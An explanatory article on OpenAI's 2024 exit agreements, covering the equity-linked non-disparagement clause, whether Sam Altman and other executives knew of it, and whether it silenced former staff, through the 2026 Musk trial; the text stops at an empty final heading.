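# OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements: vested equity, non-disparagement and the question of silenced staff

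## The exit agreement and the Vox reports

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a secret, lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said he had not known. Within days, Piper had published company papers bearing his signature, and OpenAI had promised to release most former staff from the agreement. People still disagree about what the executives knew, whether the agreements silenced anyone and how far the release freed those who had signed. All three questions depend on the papers, which are hard to understand without knowing how equity works in a private company.

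### Two resignations and two reports

On Monday, May 13, OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. The resignation of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, soon overshadowed it. Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, also resigned. The team worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Sutskever had joined the board's short-lived attempt to fire Altman the previous November.

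Neither man explained his departure at first. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* called his statement "anodyne" and asked why he had not said more. Leike's message was "I resigned," though he added on Friday morning that he worried OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety. Other former staff were saying almost nothing, and Piper's report offered a reason. She had seen the exit agreement, which forbade them to criticize the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed.

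The main events, in order:

- April 10, 2023: Altman signs the agreement governing the holding company for employee equity.
- May 14, 2024: Sutskever announces that he is leaving.
- May 17: Vox publishes Piper's first report. OpenAI responds that it has never canceled anyone's vested equity and will not do so over a refusal to sign.
- May 18: Altman acknowledges on social media that the exit papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation."
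- May 22: Piper's second report appears, with the documents. OpenAI tells Vox that it is dropping the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and contacting former employees to release them.
- The same week: the first release messages reach former staff.

The two reports rest on different evidence. For the first, Piper had read the exit agreement and could cite the public account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had refused to sign. Anonymous sources close to the company told her that OpenAI's May 17 assurance reversed the policy as they had understood it. When she asked OpenAI whether this was true, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." For the second report, Vox had hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones, so readers can check the central claims against the text.

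### Earning and selling OpenAI equity

Employees of a private company who are paid partly in shares can't sell them on the open market, as employees of a listed company can. They must wait, possibly for years, for the company to arrange a tender offer, in which current and former staff may sell some of their shares to a chosen buyer. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 OpenAI arranged for about 400 current and former employees to sell up to $1.6 billion of stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share, an average of $4 million a person if SoftBank bought the full amount. Only people who had received their equity more than two years earlier could take part.

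Employees also have to earn the stake over time, which is what "vesting" means. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the leaked agreement that Altman signed, set the schedule for OpenAI staff. Nothing vested until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant vested. The rest followed in equal monthly installments over the next three years. Someone who left after two and a half years had earned 62.5 percent of the grant and forfeited the remainder. Forfeiting unvested equity is ordinary, but employees at startups tend to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid.

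OpenAI staff at the time held "units", short for profit participation units, which were claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. The cover page of the Aestas agreement warned that the company "may never make a profit" and was free to reinvest its cash instead of paying it out, so holders could not count on income from their units. Section 7.2(a) also barred them from transferring units, including by private sale, without the company's consent. OpenAI's public page about unauthorized sales describes transfers made without its written consent as void. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one former employee said that chances to sell came only occasionally and that OpenAI did not allow them to donate the equity or give it to a colleague.

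That left tender offers, and Section 7.9 gave control of those to the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity with Altman as its chief executive. The manager decided when a sale took place, at what price, who could take part and how many units they could sell.

### What leavers signed

An employee who resigned received a separation letter. The 2024 version, which OpenAI (2024) issued over the names of Diane Yoon, its vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, its general counsel, stopped vesting on the last day of work and declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company. That status started a 60-day period under section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement. A withdrawn member who did not deliver a general release within that period lost every remaining unit, including vested ones, and had to return any payments received on them since leaving. According to the letter, employees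 with vested units had to sign "within 60 days in order to retain such Units."

A general release is normally a waiver in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue over things that happened during the job. Section 7.5(c) describes a release of that kind, covering "claims against the Company and the other Members" up to the date of departure, and doesn't mention criticism or secrecy. An employee who read it carefully on joining could reasonably have expected to sign only a waiver on leaving. But the same clause required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company," and OpenAI used that discretion to require more than a waiver.

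The document it sent did contain a broad waiver, covering claims of discrimination, defamation and whistleblowing among many others. In paragraph 14, the employee also agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise protected the company and its officers, directors, employees and equity holders. It had no exception for true statements or those based only on public information, and no end date, which is why Piper described it as lasting for life.

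Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever." The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of them talked. A separate clause on company information covered OpenAI's staffing, practices and "philosophies" as well as trade secrets.

Leavers also promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with employees, prospective employees, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treated this promise as a ban on any act that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton objected that it was meant only to stop leavers from stealing business relationships, and a note in the post records his objection. The wording favors Hilton's reading, since it covers relationships with specific groups, not the company's value in general. Still, a former employee who publicly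 urged engineers not to join OpenAI would have had some reason to worry about the words "prospective employees."

The release still allowed a signer to file a charge with a government agency, cooperate with an investigation, obey a court order or exercise rights under federal labor law to act together with colleagues. But a blog post arguing that OpenAI was careless about safety had no obvious protection. If OpenAI could establish a breach, paragraph 11 made the signer liable for all the damages the company might incur and entitled OpenAI to recover its legal fees and the signer's equity.

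A contract ordinarily requires each side to give something of value, which lawyers call consideration. In exit agreements, companies often offer severance pay. Paragraph 1 of OpenAI's agreement offered only that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date," with no new money or equity. Piper wrote in her second report that this was the first thing that startled her, because it meant OpenAI was paying people with what they already had.

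OpenAI had a legal argument for requiring a release of claims. It told one departing employee that its authority came from the holding-company agreement, and on that reading the units had always depended on a release. The argument is weaker for the rest of the exit agreement, because the release of claims that employees accepted as a condition of taking the units does not easily justify a permanent promise not to criticize the company.

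The non-disparagement promise predated its link to equity. In a message leaked to Vox, Kwon told colleagues that the equity provision had been in place since 2019. Another commenter on the LessWrong post had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a non-profit, and had signed a non-disparagement agreement with no equity at stake.

### Seven days, and then the tender offer

Sixty days would have been enough time to find a lawyer, but paragraph 24 made the release void unless the departing employee signed it within seven. Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired on that schedule. Missing the seven-day deadline did not by itself cancel any units, but it left the employee without a valid release to sign while the sixty-day period ran, and dependent on OpenAI to send another copy.

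In the leaked emails, one employee asked for an extra week to review the documents and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days." When another asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity," and added that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book." Piper put that last claim to four experts in employment and labor law. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual."

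One former employee, whom Vox did not name, declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal counsel. In later documents, OpenAI no longer mentioned cancellation but warned him that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other opportunity to sell that the company might sponsor.

This second threat could put nearly as much pressure on a leaver as the first. Suppose he holds vested units worth $2 million at the last tender price. If OpenAI cancels them, he has nothing. If OpenAI lets him keep them but excludes him from every tender offer, he still owns a claim on profits that the company may never make and need not distribute. He cannot sell the units to an outsider without OpenAI's consent, borrow against them or give them away. They are not worthless, since they might pay something eventually or become saleable if the company went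 public. But OpenAI could deny him any cash from them for years and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, the company said that former employees had historically "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. The statement addressed the concern about people who join competitors, but not what would happen to someone who had refused to sign.

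The documents establish the wording of the agreements and the pressure on a few individuals. The claim that most departing employees gave in comes from Piper's reporting, as does one former employee's remark about a "legal retaliation toolbox." She could not determine who had authorized the tender-offer threat. But the representative who wrote that the warning applied to everyone was describing a general practice, and later documents referred to signing "as required by company policy," so it seems unlikely that one overzealous staff member was improvising.

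Former employees told Piper that they were still nervous after OpenAI's public assurances, because the holding-company agreement gave it other ways to act against them. Vox reported that the company could reduce the vested equity of any employee it terminated to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion." Section 7.5(d) of the Aestas agreement is somewhat narrower. It gives the company that power only over members removed on certain listed grounds, and simply no longer working at OpenAI is not one of them. One listed ground is a good-faith finding by the company that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. If the company wanted to punish a prominent critic, it could at least try to argue that this ground applied.

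Section 7.8(g) also allowed OpenAI to redeem a former employee's units for cash at fair market value whenever it chose, but former employees could not require it to buy them. Anyone who left and wanted to keep their units in the hope of a higher price therefore depended on the company's goodwill, whether or not they had signed a release.

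## Did Altman and other executives know?

Altman posted his apology on May 18, 2024, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that "there was a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs" and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. Jason Kwon also took the blame in the message to colleagues that Vox obtained, writing, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." He said the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

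Four days after the apology, Piper published the agreement with Altman's signature on it. Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know." Piper wrote, more cautiously, that it was hard to understand how the executives could have signed the papers without realizing what was going on. This is a kind of accusation, but it leaves open the possibility that they were negligent.

Whether Altman knew depends on which of three things is meant: that the holding-company documents allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity, that the exit papers threatened departing employees with cancellation, or that OpenAI's staff were using the threat to hurry people into signing. A chief executive could know what the holding-company documents allowed without knowing what his personnel department was emailing to departing employees. Altman's post doesn't make clear how much he was denying. If "this" refers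 only to the provision in the exit papers, his signature on a different document does not contradict him. Most readers took him to mean that he had not known OpenAI had any such power over vested equity, and on that reading the signature is a serious problem.

### What the signatures prove

Four executives put their names to the papers that Vox published.

| Executive | Document | What it provided about equity |
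|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Holding-company agreement, April 10, 2023 | A leaver who gives no release within 60 days loses all units; the company controls tender offers |
| Jason Kwon, general counsel and later chief strategy officer | Separation letter | The leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
| Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Separation letter | The same |
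| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | General release, with the non-disparagement clause | The leaver keeps vested units in return for signing |

In contract law, a signature usually binds the signer and makes them responsible, whether or not they read the document. It is much less useful for establishing what they knew, because people often sign documents without reading them, and chief executives probably do so more than most.

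The company's defense is strongest on the holding-company agreement. The document restated an earlier one, and if Kwon had the date right, the clause was about four years old when Altman signed. Lawyers who bring an executive an amended agreement normally point out what has changed, so Altman may have had no reason to look at a clause that hadn't. Others missed it too, including Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who discovered the clause only in 2024, according to Futurism, and who later told a reporter that a large part of his life's savings was in the company's equity. Even a careful reader of section 7.5(c) would not have learned from it that departing employees were promising silence.

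However, Altman was familiar with the arrangement. He had been running OpenAI since 2019, the year the provision appeared, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, as Vox noted, so the conditions under which they could lose it were important. When Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized for the distress caused and promised to do better. Piper also asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted his signature, and OpenAI did not respond. It could have given the embarrassing but believable answer that he had signed on his lawyers' advice without reading the whole document. Its silence is weak evidence, though, because companies that expect lawsuits often avoid answering such questions.

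Altman's signature makes him responsible for the clause and makes it somewhat harder to believe he had never heard of it, but it doesn't prove that he had.

### The threat in the exit papers

The position of the other executives is worse. Kwon and Yoon's separation letter stated the threat in one sentence that a reader without legal training could understand, and Kwon is a lawyer. His word "catch" suggests a mistake that everyone had missed. Perhaps the personnel department attached his name to a template that he had approved years before and never looked at again. But the letter was the company's formal notice of what departing employees stood to lose, and a general counsel is responsible for knowing what such notices contain. It seems more likely that Kwon had stopped thinking about the sentence than that he had never known of it. Lightcap signed the release itself, whose first paragraph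 offered departing employees only units they had already earned.

Altman's signature is not on either of these documents. The case that he knew about them is circumstantial, but it is stronger than the argument from the 2023 signature. Departing employees were agreeing never to criticize OpenAI, and the company was paying them no severance in return. Anyone who knew both facts should have wondered why people kept agreeing, and the obvious explanation was that they had something to lose. This argument holds only if Altman knew before May 2024 that non-disparagement was a routine part of leaving. He did not deny knowing that in his post, where he disclaimed only the equity provision. Still, no published message or memo shows him discussing the terms on which people left.

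### Could it have passed as boilerplate?

If the exit papers were ordinary legal drafting, an executive might well have approved them without close scrutiny, and part of them was ordinary. Law firms give startups severance templates that contain a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the terms confidential. Companies want the first because they can't easily answer a dismissed employee's public complaints without risking a lawsuit, and the second because they don't want one person's severance to become the starting point for the next negotiation. Someone who would rather keep the right to complain can turn the severance down.

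One contracts lawyer, who spoke anonymously, defended OpenAI's papers, arguing that employees who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause and that anyone who signs without consulting a lawyer has only themselves to blame. But the lawyer thought a seven-day deadline was highly unusual and unacceptable, and did not agree that a company could demand a "release of claims" and then use it to extract a secret promise of permanent silence.

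The link to vested equity is the hardest part to pass off as boilerplate. Benton-Hayes, the employment lawyer, called it egregious. The holding-company agreement, the separation letter and the release all had to provide for it, which doesn't happen because a lawyer left an old paragraph in a template. Someone at OpenAI, or at a firm it hired, understood how the documents fitted together, though that person may have been well below Altman, done the work in 2019 and left years ago.

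Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, also had secret agreements. In mid-2024 a critic on LessWrong alleged that it had paid at least one employee to promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had recognized that this practice conflicted with its mission. But he wrote that "we have never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity" and that doing so "would be highly unusual."

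McCandlish also said some of the old agreements were unclear about whether signers could reveal them. People who had seen such agreements said they were clear, and a former employee confirmed that his own explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence. In a second reply, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement," and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

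The comparison with Anthropic makes it more plausible that OpenAI's executives didn't know. The former Anthropic employee said he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about the employee's agreement, so a founder can apparently be wrong about his own company's exit papers without anyone assuming bad faith. But Anthropic, which used secret non-disparagement agreements itself and so had an incentive to present its habits as normal, still treated the equity threat as out of bounds. That suggests the threat was unusual, and the more unusual a term is, the more likely it is that somebody asked a senior person before adopting it.

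### February, April and the papers of April 29

Kwon's "~month ago" dates the discovery to the second half of April 2024. In another version of the company's account, OpenAI noticed the problem in February and began to revise the papers in April. In both versions, OpenAI knew about the language before it stopped using it, since exit papers dated April 29, 2024, and signed by Lightcap still contained it. Nineteen days later, on May 18, Altman referred to "our previous exit docs."

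OpenAI could have told the people then leaving that it would not cancel their units, as it told the public on the day Piper's first report appeared. If the February date is right, it had more than two months to do so. Kwon's team may have been working on new legal templates, which do take companies weeks to replace, but OpenAI did not need them to stop the harm. We can fault the company without guessing at Altman's state of mind, since by its own account the people in charge of the papers had already noticed the problem.

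Altman's account also does not fully explain the dates. Either Kwon's team found that OpenAI had been threatening to cancel former employees' equity and did not tell Altman for about a month, or they told him and "i did not know" refers to an earlier period. The sentence from his post does not give the date he found out.

Somebody at OpenAI knew about the pressure on individual leavers, because somebody there was applying it. Vox found that the company switched from threatening to cancel leavers' equity to threatening to exclude them from tender offers after a former employee challenged the legality of the first agreement. The change looks like a considered response to that challenge. A company entity that Altman headed had the power to exclude leavers from sales, so it is fair to ask whether he approved the threat.

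### "We have never clawed back anyone's vested equity"

The central assurance in Altman's post was that OpenAI had never canceled anyone's vested equity. This is probably true, and no former employee has come forward with a canceled grant to disprove it. But it is also what one would expect if the threat was working, because OpenAI had cause to cancel units only when a departing employee refused to sign, and most signed.

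The threat didn't need to be very credible, either. Suppose a leaver with vested units worth $2 million thought there was only a one in twenty chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she didn't sign. Refusing would still cost her $100,000 on average, and most people would sign rather than give up that much for the right to make criticisms they might never make.

Altman's assurance also didn't mention the threat to bar a former employee from tender offers, which OpenAI could have carried out without making the assurance false. He went on to write "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." That was welcome as a promise about the future, but it was wrong about the documents then in force, because the holding-company agreement still made vested units conditional on a release.

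Altman's post would have misled a reader who relied on it. Whether he meant it to mislead depends on whether he knew about the tender-offer threat when he wrote it, and there is no evidence that he did.

### Markov's declaration and the 2026 trial

In April 2025 Markov, by then a researcher at Anthropic, made the most direct accusation of lying on record. His three-page declaration accompanied a brief by twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much Altman knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

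Markov's allegation that Altman lied concerned an all-hands meeting. In his account, as summarized by Futurism, Altman told staff there that he had not known about the clause, and Vox published the papers with Altman's signature immediately afterward. The account shows Altman making his denial to employees in person as well as on social media, but it adds less evidence that the denial was false. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quoted Markov's explanation, which begins "This course of events led me to believe." After hearing the denial and seeing the signature, he drew the same conclusion that many outsiders drew from the document. He did not describe a conversation or message in which Altman showed that he knew.

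Markov worked for a competitor, which is a reason for caution. But he told Goldman that, because of his OpenAI equity, he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. He also wrote publicly that the filing had nothing to do with supporting Musk. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he alleged about Altman. The judge later refused to accept the brief, so she did not weigh his account.

Musk's case reached a jury in the spring of 2026, and Altman's honesty became one of its main subjects. On May 12, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he always told the truth. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman answered. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports this answer alongside testimony from Sutskever, who confirmed that he had written a 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern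 of lying." Helen Toner, a former board member, told the jury that the board had fired Altman because of a pattern of behavior concerning his "honesty and candor." Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the courtroom, wrote that Molo spent so long on the people who had called Altman a liar that the judge wanted him to move on.

None of these three accounts of the trial describes Altman answering questions about the exit papers. The nearest thing to a parallel is in The Mendocino Voice (2026), which reports that Molo challenged Altman over his 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. The statement left out an indirect interest he held through another company. Like the assurance about clawbacks, it was defensible as worded but omitted something that mattered.

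The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Sutskever sent his memos in the fall of 2023 and Amodei had left in 2020, so neither was writing about the denial of May 2024. If accurate, their complaints make it more likely that Altman would lie under pressure, but they do not show that this denial was a lie. Several of the witnesses against him had also helped to fire him.

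The fairest reading of the published evidence is that oversight failed seriously, but nobody has been shown to have lied. Altman largely conceded the failure when he wrote "i should have." Kwon's claim that he didn't notice is much harder to accept, because he was the general counsel and his name was on the letter.

### Records that could settle it

The documents sent with the holding-company agreement in April 2023 are the most likely to settle the matter. Lawyers usually send an executive a summary with a document of that size, or a copy marked to show the changes. A summary that mentioned the loss of vested units would all but refute Altman's denial on the broad reading. A marked copy that showed section 7.5(c) as unchanged text would support his denial. If OpenAI used an electronic signing service, the service's logs might show how long he had the file open.

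The useful records on the exit papers would be the drafting correspondence from 2019, any message to Altman about leavers who were refusing to sign, and whatever Kwon's team wrote down when it made its "catch," including the list of people it told. Someone must have given the instruction to switch from cancellation to tender offers, probably in writing. OpenAI holds nearly all of this material. It could claim that much of it is privileged as legal advice, but the privilege belongs to the company, which could waive it if the records support Altman's account.

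## Did the agreements silence critics?

The exit agreements mattered to people outside OpenAI mainly if they kept former staff from saying something the public needed to hear. The charge that they did contains three claims: that the agreements forbade former staff to criticize the company, that those people had serious criticisms, and that they would have voiced them if free to. The papers prove only the first, and only for people who signed. The other two depend on what particular people thought and why they kept quiet. On that evidence, the agreements probably did suppress some criticism, but less than confidentiality rules and the wish to stay on good terms with the company did.

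Some people think the agreements hid a great deal. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, had wondered why so few current or former employees explained what was wrong during the board's attempt to fire Altman. In a post reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that he had attributed the silence to social pressure but now thought the agreements were a bigger factor. The number of departures gives his view some support. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half the staff who once worked on long-term risks had left within several months. But people also leave because their team shrinks or another employer makes a better offer.

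Others doubt that most departing staff wanted to say much. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that most people aren't inclined to disparage a former employer. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that staff had always been free to voice worries about AGI publicly, with the support of the labs' leaders, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. But a company can tolerate worry about AI in general much more easily than criticism of its own conduct.

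### Why silence told outsiders so little

A secret promise makes silence hard to interpret, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 people leave a company. Half have a serious criticism of it, and the other half are content and say nothing. If everyone is free to talk and 40 percent of the critics speak up, the public hears from 20 people. Of the 80 who stay silent, 30 are critics, so a former employee who stays silent has a 37.5 percent chance of being a critic. That is lower than the initial 50 percent, so the silence is mildly reassuring.

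Suppose instead that all 100 leavers are bound by a promise so effective that only one of the 50 critics (2 percent) speaks. Of the 99 people who stay silent, 49 are critics, so there is a 49.5 percent chance that a silent leaver is a critic. An observer who knows about the promise therefore learns almost nothing from the silence.

An observer who doesn't know about the agreement will badly underestimate the number of critics. If 50 of 100 departing employees are critics but only one speaks up, someone who assumes that about 40 percent of critics speak up will conclude that there are only two or three. The clause that kept the agreement secret therefore did more damage to public knowledge than an openly acknowledged non-disparagement promise would have done.

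The silence of people under such a promise would be just as uninformative if only 5 percent of those who left OpenAI were critics, rather than the half assumed in the example. The quiet before May 2024 is therefore not proof of either suppression or contentment.

### The LessWrong survey

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked former staff who were free of the non-disparagement promise to say so publicly, so that the others' silence would be more conspicuous. The name comes from "warrant canaries," statements on companies' websites that the government has never demanded their clients' data. A company that receives such a demand under a gag order can remove the statement without mentioning the demand.

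The post listed over 500 people who might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released from the terms by then, and seven had reported that the terms did not apply to them. The two groups may overlap.

The 500 people listed are possible signers, not confirmed ones, and corrections to the post show why the difference matters. The post had named some former employees in influential policy and evaluation jobs as examples of people OpenAI might have silenced. Four of them got in touch and were removed from the examples. Three said they had never signed, while the fourth, Beth Barnes, had.

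Barnes was head of research at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Her comment, which Zvi reproduced under her name, is the most detailed first-hand account of how the clause affected someone who signed it. As far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She had assumed that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue people for saying something true and reasonable. It had not occurred to her that the company could take back her equity. She sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest.

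She did say that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI labs beyond a few people they trusted. But she thought other pressures were stronger than the clause. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything a person had seen inside a lab, so a non-disparagement clause further restricted only criticism based on public information. Labs also had informal power. They could lose interest in joint research, enforce confidentiality more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. And many researchers wanted people to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

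Barnes is only one witness, and her case was unusual. Someone who still held millions of dollars in units and read the clause literally would probably have felt more constrained by it. Barnes also conceded that signing had probably affected her somewhat, because she wanted to be known for keeping her agreements so that labs would trust her with their secrets. By her account, the promise could discourage criticism without any further threat once OpenAI had the signature.

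The experience of Jeremy Schlatter, the 2017 employee who had no equity at stake, supports the same conclusion. After the Vox reports, he received an email releasing him from the non-disparagement clause. He wanted to say so publicly but noticed that he was still barred from acknowledging that the agreement existed, so he wrote to the personnel department and stayed quiet until he got permission. He thought he might have been "unusually cautious or pedantic." His is the clearest case of the agreement stopping someone from speaking, though it only stopped him from saying that he had been released from the non-disparagement clause.

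Hilton, who had been under the agreement himself and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, thought enforcing it would have looked so bad that its effect depended mainly on how constrained each person felt. He wrote that some might have felt very constrained and others might never have noticed the clause, and added that "we don't have great visibility into this."

He also noted that OpenAI's joining papers had threatened employees with the loss of vested equity if the company fired them for "cause," which included a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI had withdrawn that term by June 2024. This complicates Barnes's ranking, because until then an employee who saw confidentiality as the real obstacle to speaking might have been worrying about the same equity.

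### Former staff in policy and evaluation posts

An early version of the LessWrong post counted at least 12 former OpenAI employees in AI policy and six in safety evaluation, some of them at government institutes. It argued that people cannot credibly evaluate or regulate a company they have promised not to criticize. Hilton replied that such jobs don't involve disparaging companies, and that officials would want to avoid doing so anyway because they don't want to look partisan. Several of the jobs also required people to give up equity in AI labs.

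Another commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* gave a good answer to this. An evaluation that rated OpenAI well below its competitors, or a policy paper attacking its leaders' decisions, might count as disparagement. Even if it didn't, its author might fear that OpenAI would find a way to retaliate. She might sincerely say that the agreement had never influenced her work, but outsiders would be unwise to rely on that, and she had promised not to tell them about the agreement.

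Hilton was right to want evidence before anyone accused a specific official of a breach of trust. But an institute hiring someone to assess OpenAI's models needs to know beforehand if that person has promised not to disparage the company, whether or not the promise later affects their work. Giving up the equity would remove the financial motive but would not cancel the promise.

### Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Leike

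Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The exit papers and his exchanges with the company convinced him that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical, and the company accepted his decision.

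Gazetteer SF valued Kokotajlo's equity at about $1.7 million, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued it at about $2 million. When simeon_c, a LessWrong user, proposed raising money to compensate him, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented him for free, mentioned its restoration in an article for CNN. According to Quartz, OpenAI's assurance about vested equity also covered people who had not signed. Because Kokotajlo resigned in April, his 60-day deadline could not have passed before May 31, and by then OpenAI had publicly abandoned the threat. His refusal therefore doesn't show whether the company would have carried it out, though he expected it to when he refused.

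He refused to sign without having a disclosure ready. "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet," he told LessWrong readers, adding that media attention scared him a bit. This counts against the idea that departing employees had secrets that only the agreement kept them from revealing. It also shows that people who sign a lifelong non-disparagement promise give up the right to make criticisms they have not yet thought of.

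Leopold Aschenbrenner, a superalignment researcher whom OpenAI fired that April, also declined to sign. According to Zvi, the company fired him just before his first equity vested and offered him nearly $1 million in equity if he signed. In June he gave a public account that was much more specific than most. He said OpenAI had broken its promise to give the superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power, and that human resources had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. Aschenbrenner's account is only his side of the dispute, but signing would have committed him not to give it.

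Both men became prominent critics. But people with criticisms to make are also the most likely to refuse such an agreement, so these two cases can't show what the people who signed would otherwise have said.

Jan Leike left OpenAI on a Tuesday, according to Getahun in Business Insider, and criticized its attitude to safety that Friday. He was still within the seven-day deadline for signing the exit papers, so he did not need to have signed yet, and if he had, his posts would have been an obvious breach. The non-disparagement clause therefore probably did not bind him, though the dates alone don't prove it. He still took a risk, because OpenAI could have refused to accept a release from him afterward.

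### The Right to Warn letter and the amicus brief

If the non-disparagement clause had been the main obstacle to criticism, its removal in late May 2024 should have brought out much more specific criticism. On June 4, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They blamed their own silence on "broad confidentiality agreements." They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and to support open criticism. They also asked for no retaliation against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

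Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) observed that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. Kokotajlo made one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article: some OpenAI staff thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this. On a podcast soon afterward, he hesitated when the hosts pressed him for examples of recklessness. He said that confidentiality made the subject "tricky," and that the dangers of AGI were in any case clear from public information.

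The lack of detail could mean that former employees had little to reveal, or equally that they were still afraid. Lessig, who by then represented 15 former employees, told Gazetteer SF that they still worried about legal liability despite Altman's assurances. Six of the 13 signers withheld their names. Four of those six still worked at OpenAI and had signed no exit papers, which suggests that they feared something other than the non-disparagement clause. Another signer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about and had signed because he thought employees should have the right to warn.

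William Saunders is perhaps the best example of a critic who began to speak once the promise no longer bound him. *OpenAI Exodus*, a post about the departures from OpenAI's safety teams, records that he resigned from the superalignment team on February 15, 2024, and answered "no comment" when people asked why. In June he signed the letter under his own name. The agreement may well have held him back, but other circumstances had also changed by then. A dozen others signed with him, and journalists wanted to hear from them.

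In April 2025 he was also among the 12 former employees who filed the amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit. Such briefs let people who are not parties to a case present their views to the court. Most of the 12 had worked in AI safety, alignment or policy, Goldman reported. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had drawn them to the company. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would remain and that it was only turning its existing for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

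The brief contains less long-suppressed criticism than its 12 names might suggest. Four of the 12 had already signed the Right to Warn letter openly. At least two, Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger, had never been bound by the non-disparagement clause. The brief opposed a restructuring plan that OpenAI announced after dropping the clause, so nobody could have objected to the plan while the clause was in force. Even Todor Markov's attack on Altman's honesty arose from the dispute over the exit papers.

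### Testimony under oath

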